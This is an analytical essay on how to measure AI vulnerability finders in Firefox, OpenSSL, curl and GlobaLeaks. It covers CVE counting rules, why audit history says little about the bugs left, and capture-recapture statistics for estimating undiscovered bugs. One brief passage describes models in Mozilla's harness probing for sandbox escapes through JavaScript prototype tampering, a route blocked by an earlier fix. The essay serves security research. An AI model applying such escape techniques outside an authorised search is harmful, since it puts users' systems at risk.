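Firefox 150 shows how much a bug count depends on the counting rule. The release fixed about 354 security bugs and had 41 CVEs, and Mozilla credited 271 bugs to Mythos. One reader of Schneier's blog found only three entries in the release notes that named Claude and suspected that Mozilla had exaggerated. According to Mozilla, it lists internally found bugs in rollups, which is where the 271 were. The three entries were for bugs that Anthropic's researchers had reported a couple of months earlier.

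The end of the rollups makes comparisons of CVE counts over time just as misleading. The number of bugs fell by half between Firefox 150 and Firefox 159, but the number of CVEs rose from 41 to 167. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts are not a reliable measure of security, because vendors don't have to assign CVEs to bugs they find themselves.

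Severity also depends partly on policy. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it produces a symptom such as a use-after-free in normal browsing, without checking whether anyone could build a working attack on it. The rule makes sense for deciding what to fix, since building attacks takes time. But a project that required a working attack would have counted fewer than 180 serious bugs among Mythos's 271. Including bugs with no security consequence can change the count even more. Opus 4.6's total for February was 22 without them and more than 100 with them.

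Some headline counts include reports that nobody has checked. Separately from the partners' own searches, Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities. Independent security firms had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 90.6% of them, or about 1,590, valid. The newsletter Resilient Cyber doubts that this rate necessarily holds for the whole set, though most of the other findings may be real too. The newsletter projects 3,900 serious bugs by applying the firms' results to the 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical, which suggests that the firms mainly checked findings with those ratings. The less serious findings could have a higher or lower share of false alarms.

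Bundling several bugs into one CVE makes a finder look worse, while counting minor or unconfirmed bugs makes it look better. These choices matter a great deal when a company compares its own count with a figure from somebody else's project, but not much when the same people judge every finder's reports by the same rule.

### Before and after

Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Each partner was compared with its own earlier rate, so differences between companies don't distort the results. But the comparisons are between a month of ordinary work and a month in which the partner had a new model, the attention of its managers and, in Mozilla's case, a new harness and over 100 contributors. Palo Alto's figure is for patches, so it also depends on how many engineers were writing them.

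Even if a partner had changed only the model, the first month would be a poor guide to later ones. An established process mostly finds recent bugs, because it has already found most of the old ones it can find. A new finder can also find bugs that the old process has missed over the years. For example, Mozilla's pipeline found a 15-year-old bug in an HTML element for captions and a 20-year-old one in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents.

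Suppose that a project's programmers introduce 25 vulnerabilities a month, and the old process finds 20 of them and misses 5. After twenty years, 1,200 missed vulnerabilities have piled up. A new finder that catches a quarter of these in its first month will find 300, or fifteen times the usual 20. Once the backlog is gone, it can't find more than the 25 a month that programmers introduce on average, so the lasting increase is at most 25%. The fifteenfold increase is real, but it depends mostly on how long the old process had been missing vulnerabilities, so treating it as a measure of skill gives far too high an estimate.

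### Who else was looking at OpenSSL?

OpenSSL is a cryptographic library that much of the internet relies on for secure connections. In January 2026 its maintainers published 12 CVEs together, all found by AISLE. By Resilient Cyber's count, AISLE found 13 of the 14 CVEs across that release and the one in autumn 2025. Some of these bugs had been in the code for decades, despite extensive fuzzing and several audits.

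As with curl, the known vulnerabilities are only those that somebody reported, so finding 12 out of 12 does not show perfect recall. The harder other people were searching at the same time, the stronger the evidence of high recall.

AISLE's 12 out of 12 does show that it found more than everyone else put together. If AISLE had been responsible for half of all the new finds in OpenSSL, and each CVE were an independent draw, it would have found all 12 only once in 4,096 tries. If its true share had been four fifths, it would have done so about 7% of the time, so a share of that size is still plausible. Bugs that come from one search are often related, which makes finding all 12 likelier than these figures suggest. But AISLE could have had a large share either because its tool was much better than the others or because few other groups were running an AI finder on OpenSSL in late 2025. We would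 need to know how much the others spent to tell these explanations apart, and there seems to be no public record of that.

If a bug has survived twenty years of fuzzing and audits, those methods probably weren't about to find it, but other AI finders might have been. By autumn 2026 a popular target could have many capable searchers at once. Among the first 20 entries in the advisory for Firefox 158, Mozilla's own staff reported nine, Amy Burnett of OpenAI reported six, and five outsiders reported one each. When several good finders search the same code, the fastest gets all the credit for bugs that any of them would have found, even if a rival reaches the same bugs only a week later.

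This bias overstates how much better the first finder is than the rest. It matters most when planning a defence, where only the extra finds count.

### What a single case can establish

A single case can show that a finder can find a certain kind of bug. The Firefox results show that a model in a good harness can find sandbox escapes, which Mozilla calls notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing. The model also found a bug in table layout that fuzzers had missed for years. Ottenheimer's objection doesn't affect this point, because it concerns whether a cheaper model could have done the same. But one find shows only that the probability of catching such a bug is above zero. A finder that catches 1% of sandbox escapes and one that catches 90% will both eventually have an example to publish.

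Failures are harder to interpret, but logs can help. Mozilla's engineers read their logs and saw that the models had repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by tampering with the prototypes that JavaScript objects inherit from. Outside researchers had escaped this way in recent years, and Mozilla had then frozen those prototypes by default. So the models had looked for this kind of bug, and the earlier fix had stopped them. Nobody could have told from a count of zero alone whether the models had tried this method and been blocked or had never tried it.

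A case also sets a lower limit on how many bugs the code contained. The code that Mythos searched had at least 271 vulnerabilities, regardless of which finder deserves the credit or how much the search cost. Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in 2025, or about 258 that year. If nearly all of the 271 were already in Firefox by the end of 2025, which seems likely given how old some of them were, then a year of fuzzing, audits and bug bounties missed at least as many vulnerabilities as it found.

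## Does a history of audits show how few bugs are left?

Results from different projects would be much easier to compare if we could adjust for the number of bugs left in each. Nobody can count those bugs, so people often rely on records of past searches instead. When Mythos found little in curl, Mythos's defenders pointed out how often others had audited the code. They were assuming that code with a long history of searching has few bugs left per line. If we compared two copies of one program, only one of which had been searched, the searched copy would surely have fewer bugs left. But different programs also start with different numbers of bugs, which makes their search records much harder to interpret.

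### What the records leave out

| Measure of prior scrutiny | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Number of paid audits | Which code the auditors read, how long they spent, and any audit nobody published |
| Hours of fuzzing | Code the fuzzer never reaches, and bugs that don't cause a crash |
| Fuzzing coverage (the share of lines the fuzzer has run) | Whether the inputs that ran a line could have triggered its bugs |
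| Bug-bounty reports | People who searched and found nothing, or who reported bugs without payment |
| Earlier AI scans | Private scans, and often the prompts and budget behind public ones |
| Age of the code | Whether anyone has examined it since it was written |
| Rate of change | How risky each change was, and how well anyone checked it |
| Number of reviewers | How skilled they were and what they were looking for |

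Even the count of audits can be wrong, because auditors often refuse to let a project publish their report, according to GlobaLeaks' *Security Audits*, a list from the developers of an open-source whistleblowing platform. Bounty records can be even less reliable. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*. Its bounty payments would not reflect that increase because, as AISLE notes, curl no longer pays outside researchers for vulnerabilities. Most searches leave no trace at all. Stenberg writes that countless people and AIs probe curl's code every day, and that the project can't tell how many there are or who they are.

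The number of bugs found in the past also doesn't show which of two programs has fewer left. Suppose earlier searchers found 60 bugs in one program and 20 in another. If both programs started with 100 bugs, the first has been searched better and has 40 left, while the second has 80. But if the first program started with 300 and the searchers caught a fifth of the bugs in each, the first has 240 left and the second still has 80.

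### How long vulnerabilities survive

If ordinary scrutiny removed bugs quickly, a few years of it would be good evidence that code was clean. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measures how quickly scrutiny removes them, using 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source projects. It works back from the change that fixed each vulnerability, using the project's version history to estimate when the flawed code was added. A single estimate can easily be off by two or three years, so the paper relies only on averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities.

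The average vulnerability had been in the code for 1,501 days, or about four years. The average was about two years for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and seven for OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that results when every bug has the same chance of being found each year. With an average of 1,501 days, 22% of vulnerabilities would be gone within a year, and 9% would survive ten years.

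True survival must be longer, because the sample leaves out any vulnerability that nobody had found by the end of the study. This omission also makes it harder to test whether easy bugs are found first. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no reliable difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within a project, and took this as a sign that the order of discovery is random. But a bug's type is a poor guide to how hard it is to find, since one use-after-free may crash the program constantly and another may need a rare sequence of events. A mixture of easy and hard bugs should produce more very long lifetimes than an exponential curve allows, and bugs that last that long are the most likely to be missing from the data.

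Bug lifetimes also tend to rise with the age of the code, since only old code can contain old bugs. OpenSSL's seven-year figure is therefore not evidence that people searched it badly.

### What years of fuzzing leave behind

Fuzzing has the best records of any kind of scrutiny, thanks to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed more than a thousand open-source projects, usually once a day. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects and calculated what share of projects had a bug found in their first session, their second, and so on.

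| Session | Share of projects in which fuzzing found a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.2% |

We would expect the early drop if the first sessions clear out a backlog. After that the rate hardly falls, even over two thousand sessions. At 2.2% a session, fuzzing still finds a bug in the average project on about eight days a year. So it matters a great deal whether a project has had any continuous fuzzing, but very little whether it has had 500 sessions or 1,000.

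New code explains much of this. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. The share of the code that a fuzzer covers can also shrink as a program grows. In the cryptographic library mbedtls, the fuzzer kept running about the same number of lines while developers added code, so its coverage fell steadily. Coverage had risen in 52% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 21% of the others. Fuzzers seem to find bugs mostly when they reach code they hadn't reached before, which a count of hours doesn't measure.

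A period with few bug discoveries isn't good evidence that few bugs are left, either. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that sudden spikes in discoveries often interrupted quiet periods. They also found that people rarely file CVEs for the vulnerabilities among these bugs, so a project's CVE history leaves out much of what fuzzing has removed.

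The discovery of USB vulnerabilities in Linux is a good example of a spike. One researcher reported a batch in 2017, then another in 2019 after returning to the work. Another team then fuzzed the same subsystem with a different technique and found more. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the label "already fuzzed" can be misleading even for a small part of a large system.

### Do more reviewers mean fewer vulnerabilities?

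In a 2009 study of a version of the Linux kernel, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as the rest, according to the abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list. In 2010 they added the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. In all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability. They were testing the open-source saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which implies that files more people have worked on should have fewer bugs.

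Those two studies counted people who changed the code, and every change can add a bug. A 2014 study by Meneely and colleagues comes closer to measuring scrutiny, because it counted reviewers. It covered 159,254 code reviews in Chromium and 667 vulnerabilities they missed. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the study adjusted for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

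Teams probably assign more reviewers to difficult or dangerous code, and attackers and researchers look hardest at the same code, so more of its bugs become known. All three studies are correlational and can't separate these explanations, and they don't show that reviewers cause vulnerabilities. They do suggest that the number of reviewers is a poor control, because someone who assumed that files with more reviewers had fewer bugs left would be adjusting in the wrong direction. The result about experience is more encouraging, but few projects publish how experienced their reviewers are.

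Searching code for ordinary bugs may not uncover many of its vulnerabilities. In another Chromium study, from 2015, the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities for their size.

### Six audits, then 29 more flaws

GlobaLeaks seems to be a striking case of audits leaving bugs behind. Paganini (2026), in *What an LLM Can Find*, describes it as a mature platform that had been through six professional audits in thirteen years before an AI-assisted review found 29 flaws for about $3,140. The security firm ISGroup did the review in June 2026, and its report is Ongaro and Fiorillo (2026), *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?*

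The report lists seven earlier reviews by six firms, but the most recent, in 2024, covered only the external perimeter. The application itself was last reviewed in August 2022, and the developers had made 2,652 changes since then, including 183 in May 2026 alone. The 29 flaws therefore include any that the developers had added since 2022, as well as those the auditors had missed.

The reviewers mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. In the later and more thorough phase, they took 40 categories of weakness from a standard catalogue and had a model search the whole codebase for one category at a time, which took between two and seven hours each. People then checked every candidate. Going by the ratings in the report, the 29 confirmed vulnerabilities break down as follows:

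| Severity | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 12 |
| Low | 14 |
| None (affects only old, unencrypted reports) | 1 |

Both high-severity flaws concern accounts. In one, the server never checked the current password when a user changed it, so anyone with access to a logged-in session could lock out the owner. In the other, a user could reset their password to get back into an account that an administrator had disabled. These flaws are serious for a whistleblowing platform, but an attacker needs a logged-in session for the first and access to the disabled user's mailbox for the second.

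GlobaLeaks (2026) emphasises that the vast majority of findings were low-severity or informational and that none were critical. Nearly half of the 29 vulnerabilities were medium or high, so the first claim is true only if we include the 42 suggestions for hardening the software. No finding could have been rated critical, because ISGroup's scale has no rating above high.

The $3,140 covers model fees but not the time of the people who spent much of a month separating real flaws from plausible mistakes. That is $108 for each of the 29 vulnerabilities, or $77 if we also count 12 ways to overload the service. Ongaro and Fiorillo acknowledge that they had no human-only team with the same time and budget, so the review can't show that the AI did better than people would have. A careful human team going through the same 40 categories might have found many of the same flaws.

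The case does show that code can go through many audits and still contain dozens of undiscovered flaws. Most of the 29 were ordinary oversights, such as missing checks, that a skilled auditor could recognise but might not have had time to look for everywhere.

The sixth audit of SecureDrop, another whistleblowing platform, found only three vulnerabilities, one medium and two low, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop completes sixth security audit*. The other platform had been audited a similar number of times, yet its review found almost ten times as many. SecureDrop may have far fewer bugs left, or its auditors may have searched less exhaustively or counted more strictly. The number of earlier audits doesn't help us choose between these explanations.

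### Are the newly found bugs getting younger?

On 30 April 2026, a week before the Mythos report reached curl, *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposed a test that needs no audit records. If the tools have found nearly all the old bugs, they should soon be finding only bugs that programmers have just added, so the age of the bugs they find should fall towards zero.

curl tracks this for vulnerabilities. In July 2025 the median age was about six years, down from about seven, and the average was about eight, according to Stenberg (2025), in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*. He thought the fall in the median might be a blip. In March 2026, posting as bagder, he again gave the average as eight years. By the end of April he saw no sign of a decline in either the ages or the number of bugfixes, and concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He called data from a single project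 very weak evidence, but the next six months proved him right, as curl went on to publish dozens of vulnerabilities that had already been in the code when he wrote.

His chart would change slowly even if new vulnerabilities were much younger, because it averages the ages of all vulnerabilities ever reported. Suppose a project has recorded 200 vulnerabilities with an average age of eight years, and the next 20 are brand new. The average falls only to 7.3 years. Plotting each year's finds separately would fix this.

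A worse problem is that the age of newly found vulnerabilities depends on who is searching. In the invented project from the discussion of Firefox, the old process finds 20 of each month's 25 new vulnerabilities. If it finds them soon after they appear, their average age is close to zero. After twenty years the project easily passes Stenberg's test, with 1,200 vulnerabilities still in the code. Suppose a better finder then catches 300 of those in a month, and their average age is ten years. The average age of everything found that month jumps to more than nine years, although the code has fewer vulnerabilities left than it had the month before.

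Something like this may be happening in curl. The vulnerability Stenberg announced in March 2026 set a record by surviving for 24.97 years. In June, AISLE beat the record with its bug from March 2001. Stenberg expects future tools to find bugs that today's tools miss, so even a fall to zero would show only that today's tools had found all the bugs they could.

Alexopoulos and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern from around 2016, when modern fuzzers came into wide use. They expected the average age of Linux vulnerabilities to rise sharply as fuzzers found old bugs, then drop considerably. Up to 2020 they saw neither, and memory-related vulnerabilities, which fuzzers are best at finding, followed the same trend as the others. One explanation they offer is that new fuzzing techniques kept arriving and finding more old bugs. Another is that most of the bugs fuzzers found in Linux never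 got a CVE, so they weren't in the data.

Another suggested test compares the age of vulnerabilities with the age of the code around them. This would correct for bugs being older in an ageing program, but not for the arrival of a better finder. The test works best when one unchanged finder searches the code continuously. If the bugs it finds get younger relative to the code, it is probably running out of old bugs it can find.

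### Heavily audited by what?

Each search method can find only some kinds of bug. GlobaLeaks' password flaw, for example, caused no crash, because the server ran its code as written. A fuzzer could have run for years without detecting the flaw unless somebody had first written a check for the rule it violated.

Suppose the 50 easy bugs in the example pool are crashes and the 50 hard ones are missing permission checks. After three searches by the original finder, with fixes in between, about 36 bugs remain, nearly all of them missing checks. A fourth search by the same finder would find about 4. A different finder that catches missing checks with probability 0.9 would find about 33. The code and its audit history are the same in both cases, so calling the code "heavily audited" would be accurate for the original finder but very misleading for the other.

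Audit history is therefore of limited use as a statistical control, for example as a variable in a regression that compares finders across projects. It can separate code that has been searched with a given method from code that hasn't, and the OSS-Fuzz figures suggest that this difference is large, but it reveals little about the difference between five audits and six. If the record is only loosely related to the number of bugs left, adjusting for it will leave most of the bias in place, and adjusting for something like the number of reviewers could make the bias worse.

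A useful record would list each search method separately, with the date, the parts of the code it covered, the effort spent and how much of the code has changed since. For an AI finder, the most relevant entries would be earlier scans by similar models that found bugs the maintainers had already fixed. Maintainers know least about these scans, because anyone can run one on open-source code without telling them.

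## Can the overlap between two finders reveal how many bugs remain?

When two finders search the same frozen snapshot, the overlap between their lists can indicate how many bugs remain. If nearly every bug on one list is also on the other, the finders have probably found most of what was there, but if the lists have almost nothing in common, each finder must have missed a lot, and there are probably many bugs that both missed. Capture-recapture, a family of statistical methods, uses the overlap to estimate the total number of bugs. It doesn't need a record of who searched the code before, which is a big advantage because those records are poor.

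### From frogs to bugs

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks. Aggarwal and Singh give an example with frogs in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. Someone bands 41 frogs and a week later catches 62, of which 6 have bands. About a tenth of the second catch has bands, so the 41 banded frogs should be about a tenth of all the frogs in the pond. Using the exact fraction, 6/62, gives an estimate of 424 frogs.

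Write n₁ for the size of the first catch, n₂ for the second, and m for the number of animals in both. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population, then m/n₂ = n₁/N, and so

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. We apply it to software by treating each finder's search as a catch and each bug on the first finder's list as marked.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to a 1972 report by Mills, who proposed planting artificial bugs in a program and seeing what share of them a tester found. A year later Basin used two testers and treated the first tester's finds as the planted bugs. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) reports that the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same formula in 1975 for two proofreaders checking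 a text. Aggarwal and Singh, who work for the bug-bounty company HackerOne, credit Dan Geer with applying it to security vulnerabilities about a decade ago. Around the same time, Schneier was asking whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, which matters because fixing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has six but hardly matters if it has 6,000.

### Both unknowns at once

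Suppose finder A has 30 confirmed findings, finder B has 24, and 12 bugs are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60 bugs. Together the finders have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different bugs, so about 18 remain.

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| A missed it | 12 | about 18 | about 30 |
| Total | 24 | about 36 | about 60 |

The table gives another way to reach the same answer. If B's chance of finding a bug doesn't depend on whether A found it, B's hits and misses should be in the same proportion in both rows. In the first row, B found 12 and missed 18. B also found 12 in the second row, so it should have missed about 18 there too.

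The overlap also lets us estimate each finder's recall. B's list is a sample of the bugs in the code, and A found 12 of the 24 bugs on it, so A's recall is about 50%. B found 12 of A's 30, so its recall is about 40%. One finder's yield gives one equation with two unknowns, the number of bugs and the finder's recall. A second finder adds one unknown (its recall) but two observed numbers (its yield and the overlap), so we can solve for all three unknowns.

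We need the overlap when we want to know each finder's recall, for instance to compare A with a finder that somebody tested on a different project. We can compare A with B without it, because the unknown total cancels out of the ratio of their recalls, as it did for the tools that searched curl.

These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 9 shared bugs instead of 12, the estimate would be 80, and with 15 it would be 48. If the finders share no bugs, the formula divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

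N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For A and B this gives 58.6. Chapman's version is less biased than the original formula in small samples, and it gives an estimate even when the overlap is zero, though that estimate may be poor. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated thousands of searches of documents with 30 defects. When two inspectors each had a 5% chance of finding any given defect, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gave no estimate in 924 of 1,000 runs. Chapman's always gave one, but its median error was −85%.

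The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

For A and B the variance is about 71, so the standard error is 8.4. A 95% interval for the total number of bugs, calculated on a logarithmic scale to keep it above the 42 already found, runs from 49 to 84. So even if every assumption holds, the number of unseen bugs could be from about 7 to 42.

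Klazar proves that Pólya's estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, provided that the proofreaders are independent and every error is equally easy to catch. His guarantee is very cautious. For proofreaders with A's and B's recalls, it requires about 50,000 errors in the text to ensure that the estimate is within 20% of the truth 95% of the time, while a standard approximation suggests that about 150 would be enough.

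### What has to be true

The two finders don't need to be equally good, but the code they search needs to contain the same bugs. In curl, the maintainers fixed much of what one tool found before the next tool started, so those bugs could not appear on both lists. When maintainers fix bugs between searches, a different estimate is needed, based on how quickly the number of finds falls from one search to the next. If programmers add bugs but fix none between the two searches, the formula still works, and it estimates the total number of bugs in the later version.

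The estimate also depends on matching the reports correctly. If A and B describe the same bug so differently that people count it as two, the overlap is too small and the estimate too large. Missing 3 of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 80. Biologists have the same problem when they identify animals by their DNA, because a laboratory error can make a known animal look like a new one, a "ghost" that nobody ever catches again. *Probit models for capture–recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) found evidence of such errors in a study of black bears in Michigan, and found that some bears were easier to detect than others.

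False positives also inflate the estimate. If 6 of A's 30 bugs weren't real, the estimate should have been 24 × 24 / 12 = 48 instead of 60, so including them makes it 25% too high. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while estimating how often one part of a huge computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses another. One catch was a complete list of these uses, extracted from the compiled files, and the other was a text search.

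| Text search | Share of its matches that were real | Share of real uses it found | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 81.8% | 16.1% | 1.22 |
| Improved | 87.4% | 45.2% | 1.14 |

The improved search found almost three times as many of the real uses, but the estimate was no better. Takamatsu and colleagues explain that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of exactly 1 divided by the share of entries on the other list that are real matches. Neither of two bug finders has a complete list, but their false positives inflate the estimate in the same way unless both report the same ones. Counting only confirmed findings avoids this, but it also drops any real bugs that nobody manages to confirm from both lists. If these are mostly obscure bugs, the estimate will leave out many of the obscure bugs.

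The finders must also work independently. If B sees A's reports before it starts, it will probably find more of the same bugs, and the estimate will be too low. If the finders divide the files between them, the overlap disappears and the estimate rises sharply. AI finders that never communicate may still be dependent, for example because they run on the same model.

### Easy bugs and hard bugs

The assumption most certain to fail in real code is that all bugs are equally easy to find. Suppose two identical finders search the example pool independently, with no fixes in between. Each finds, on average, 45 easy bugs and 5 hard ones. Both find a given easy bug with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a given hard bug with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the average overlap is 40.5 easy bugs and 0.5 hard ones, or 41 in total. The estimated total is then 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 bugs, although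 the pool contains 100.

By then the two finders have found 59 different bugs, so the estimate leaves 2 to be found, when 41 actually remain. Each finder's recall also appears to be 41/50, or 82%, although it is really 50%. These errors arise because each finder's list is mostly easy bugs, which the other finder is good at finding.

For two identical, independent finders, the formula gives approximately

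N / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the catch probabilities divided by their mean. In the example pool this is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and 100/1.64 = 61. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated a similar mixture, in which two skilled inspectors each found an easy defect with probability 0.72 and a hard one with probability 0.08. Chapman's estimate had a median error of zero when all the defects were easy, −27% when a third were hard and −53% when two thirds were hard. The approximation predicts −26% and −51% for the two mixtures, so it works well even with only 30 defects.

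The estimate can also be too high. The specialist finder from the earlier example catches a tenth of the easy bugs but half of the hard ones. It finds 30 bugs in the example pool, and only 7 of them are among the 50 that the original finder catches. The estimate is then 50 × 30 / 7 = 214, more than twice the true number. The formula underestimates the total if the two finders tend to find the same bugs easy, and overestimates it if one is good at catching the bugs that the other is bad at catching.

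Bugs that are easy for one finder are usually somewhat easier for others too. For example, almost any finder will notice a crash that happens on every run. The estimate from two similar finders is therefore best treated as a rough minimum for the number of bugs, and their estimated recalls as rough maximums.

### More finders

If several finders search the same snapshot, we can see how many bugs only one of them found. These bugs are more informative about the missing ones than the bugs that everybody found. Let t be the number of finders, D the number of different bugs they found together, f₁ the number that exactly one finder found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. The statistician Anne Chao showed that, for equally skilled and independent finders, the following is a lower bound on the total when the counts are at their expected values:

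N ≥ D + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the chances that zero, one or two finders find each bug. It holds however much the bugs differ in difficulty, and it is exact if they are all equally hard. Many accounts drop the factor (t − 1)/t, which makes little difference with twenty finders but doubles the estimated number of unseen bugs with two.

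The jackknife estimate, which Burnham and Overton adapted to this problem in 1978, starts from what would happen if we left out one finder. We would lose the bugs that only this finder had found, which is f₁/t bugs on average. If the number of bugs still missing shrinks in proportion to 1/t as finders are added, a little algebra gives

N = D + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁

This is the first-order version. Higher-order versions allow the shortfall to shrink in a more complicated way, and also use f₂, f₃ and so on. The second-order version is

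N = D + ((2t − 3)/t) × f₁ − ((t − 2)² / (t(t − 1))) × f₂

The next table applies the simpler formulas to the example pool, assuming that the finders are identical and independent and get exactly their expected results. The "equal catchability" column extends the Lincoln-Petersen approach to more than two finders.

| Finders | Different bugs found | Equal catchability | First-order jackknife | Chao's bound |
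|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 78.3 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 95.2 | 100.0 |

With four finders, the equal-catchability estimate implies that less than one bug is left, when 33 actually remain. With eight, its total is closer to the truth, but it implies that practically no bugs are left when about 22 remain. Chao's bound does much better from four finders on, and with eight it is exactly right. By then, nearly every easy bug appears in at least three finders' results, so f₁ and f₂ come almost entirely from the hard bugs, which all have the same catch probability in this pool. Real bugs' catch probabilities vary much more, so the bound would normally stay below the true total. The jackknife isn't a lower bound, so it can exceed the true total. With eight finders, the second-order version gives 105.

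None of these formulas can count bugs that every finder is certain to miss. Adding 1,000 bugs with a catch probability of zero to the example pool would not change any number in the table.

### Allowing for dependence

We can measure dependence between two finders with an odds ratio. In the table for A and B, this is the number of bugs that both found times the number that neither found, divided by the product of the other two cells. An odds ratio of 1 means independence, and a higher one means that the finders tend to find the same bugs. If we knew the odds ratio, we could correct the number of unseen bugs by multiplying it by that ratio:

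unseen bugs = odds ratio × (found only by A) × (found only by B) / (found by both)

For A and B, the number of unseen bugs is 18 times the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 would mean 36 unseen bugs and a total of 78, and an odds ratio of 5 would mean 90 and a total of 132. We can't tell from two lists which is right, because the odds ratio depends on the number of unseen bugs, which we are trying to estimate.

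The interval therefore has to cover a range of plausible odds ratios as well as sampling error. If we think the ratio for A and B lies between 1 and 3, the 95% interval of 49 to 84 widens to about 49 to 170. Even this may be too narrow, because in the example pool the odds ratio is (41 × 41)/(9 × 9), or about 21, although the two finders run independently. The ratio is that high only because some bugs are easier to find than others. A bug that one finder has found is probably an easy one, so the other has probably found it too.

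With three finders, the data can supply some of the missing information. There are eight possible combinations of who found a bug and who missed it, and we can count the bugs in seven of them. A log-linear model writes the logarithm of the expected count in each combination as a sum of terms: a constant, one term for each finder, and one for each pair of finders that found the bug together. The pair terms allow for dependence between any two finders. If we assume that the three together have no further interaction, the number of bugs that nobody found is

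n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

where n₁₁₀, for example, is the number of bugs that the first and second finders found but the third missed.

If three identical finders searched the example pool, 36.5 of the bugs would be found by all three. Each pair would share another 4.5 that the third missed, and each finder would find 4.5 that the other two missed. The formula gives 36.5 unseen bugs, which is correct only by luck, because the catch probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 happen to add up to 1. If the hard bugs had a catch probability of 0.05 instead, the formula would give about 10 unseen bugs when there were 43.

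The model with all three pair terms has seven unknowns to fit to seven counts, so it fits any data perfectly and we can't test it. Four finders give 15 counts, which leaves some for checking the model. But two models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give different estimates of how many bugs nobody found, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimate is right.

### Tests on human inspectors

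Software engineers have tested these methods mainly on inspections, in which several people read the same document or code and list its defects. In 1992 Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs reported on 13 reviews of requirements and designs. The inspectors searched separately before each meeting, and most reviews found between 20 and 50 defects. Nobody knew the true totals, so the researchers asked the inspectors about the estimates, and the inspectors said they seemed plausible. This is weak support for the methods, because inspectors who have all missed the same defects will find a low estimate plausible.

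Later tests used documents with known defects. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for 38 spelling and grammar mistakes planted in a text, and the estimates were too low. Splitting the mistakes into two groups by how many readers had found them, and estimating each group separately, could help, but the result depended on where they were split. A split at 40% of the readers still gave too low a total, while separating the mistakes that only one reader had found gave too high a total.

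Briand and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of the estimators, using data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Professional developers had read requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. There were eight document versions, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two, three or more inspectors from these data, and compared each team's estimate with the known total. The median errors for the small teams were:

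| What the estimator allows to vary | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −36% | −28% |
| Skill of the inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Difficulty of the defects (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

The estimates were mostly too low. With two inspectors, the first-order jackknife did worst, even though it allows for some defects being harder to find than others. For two people, it adds only half the number of defects that just one of them found to the total already found, so its estimate can never be more than one and a half times that total. If the two have found less than a third of the defects, the estimate must be more than 50% too low.

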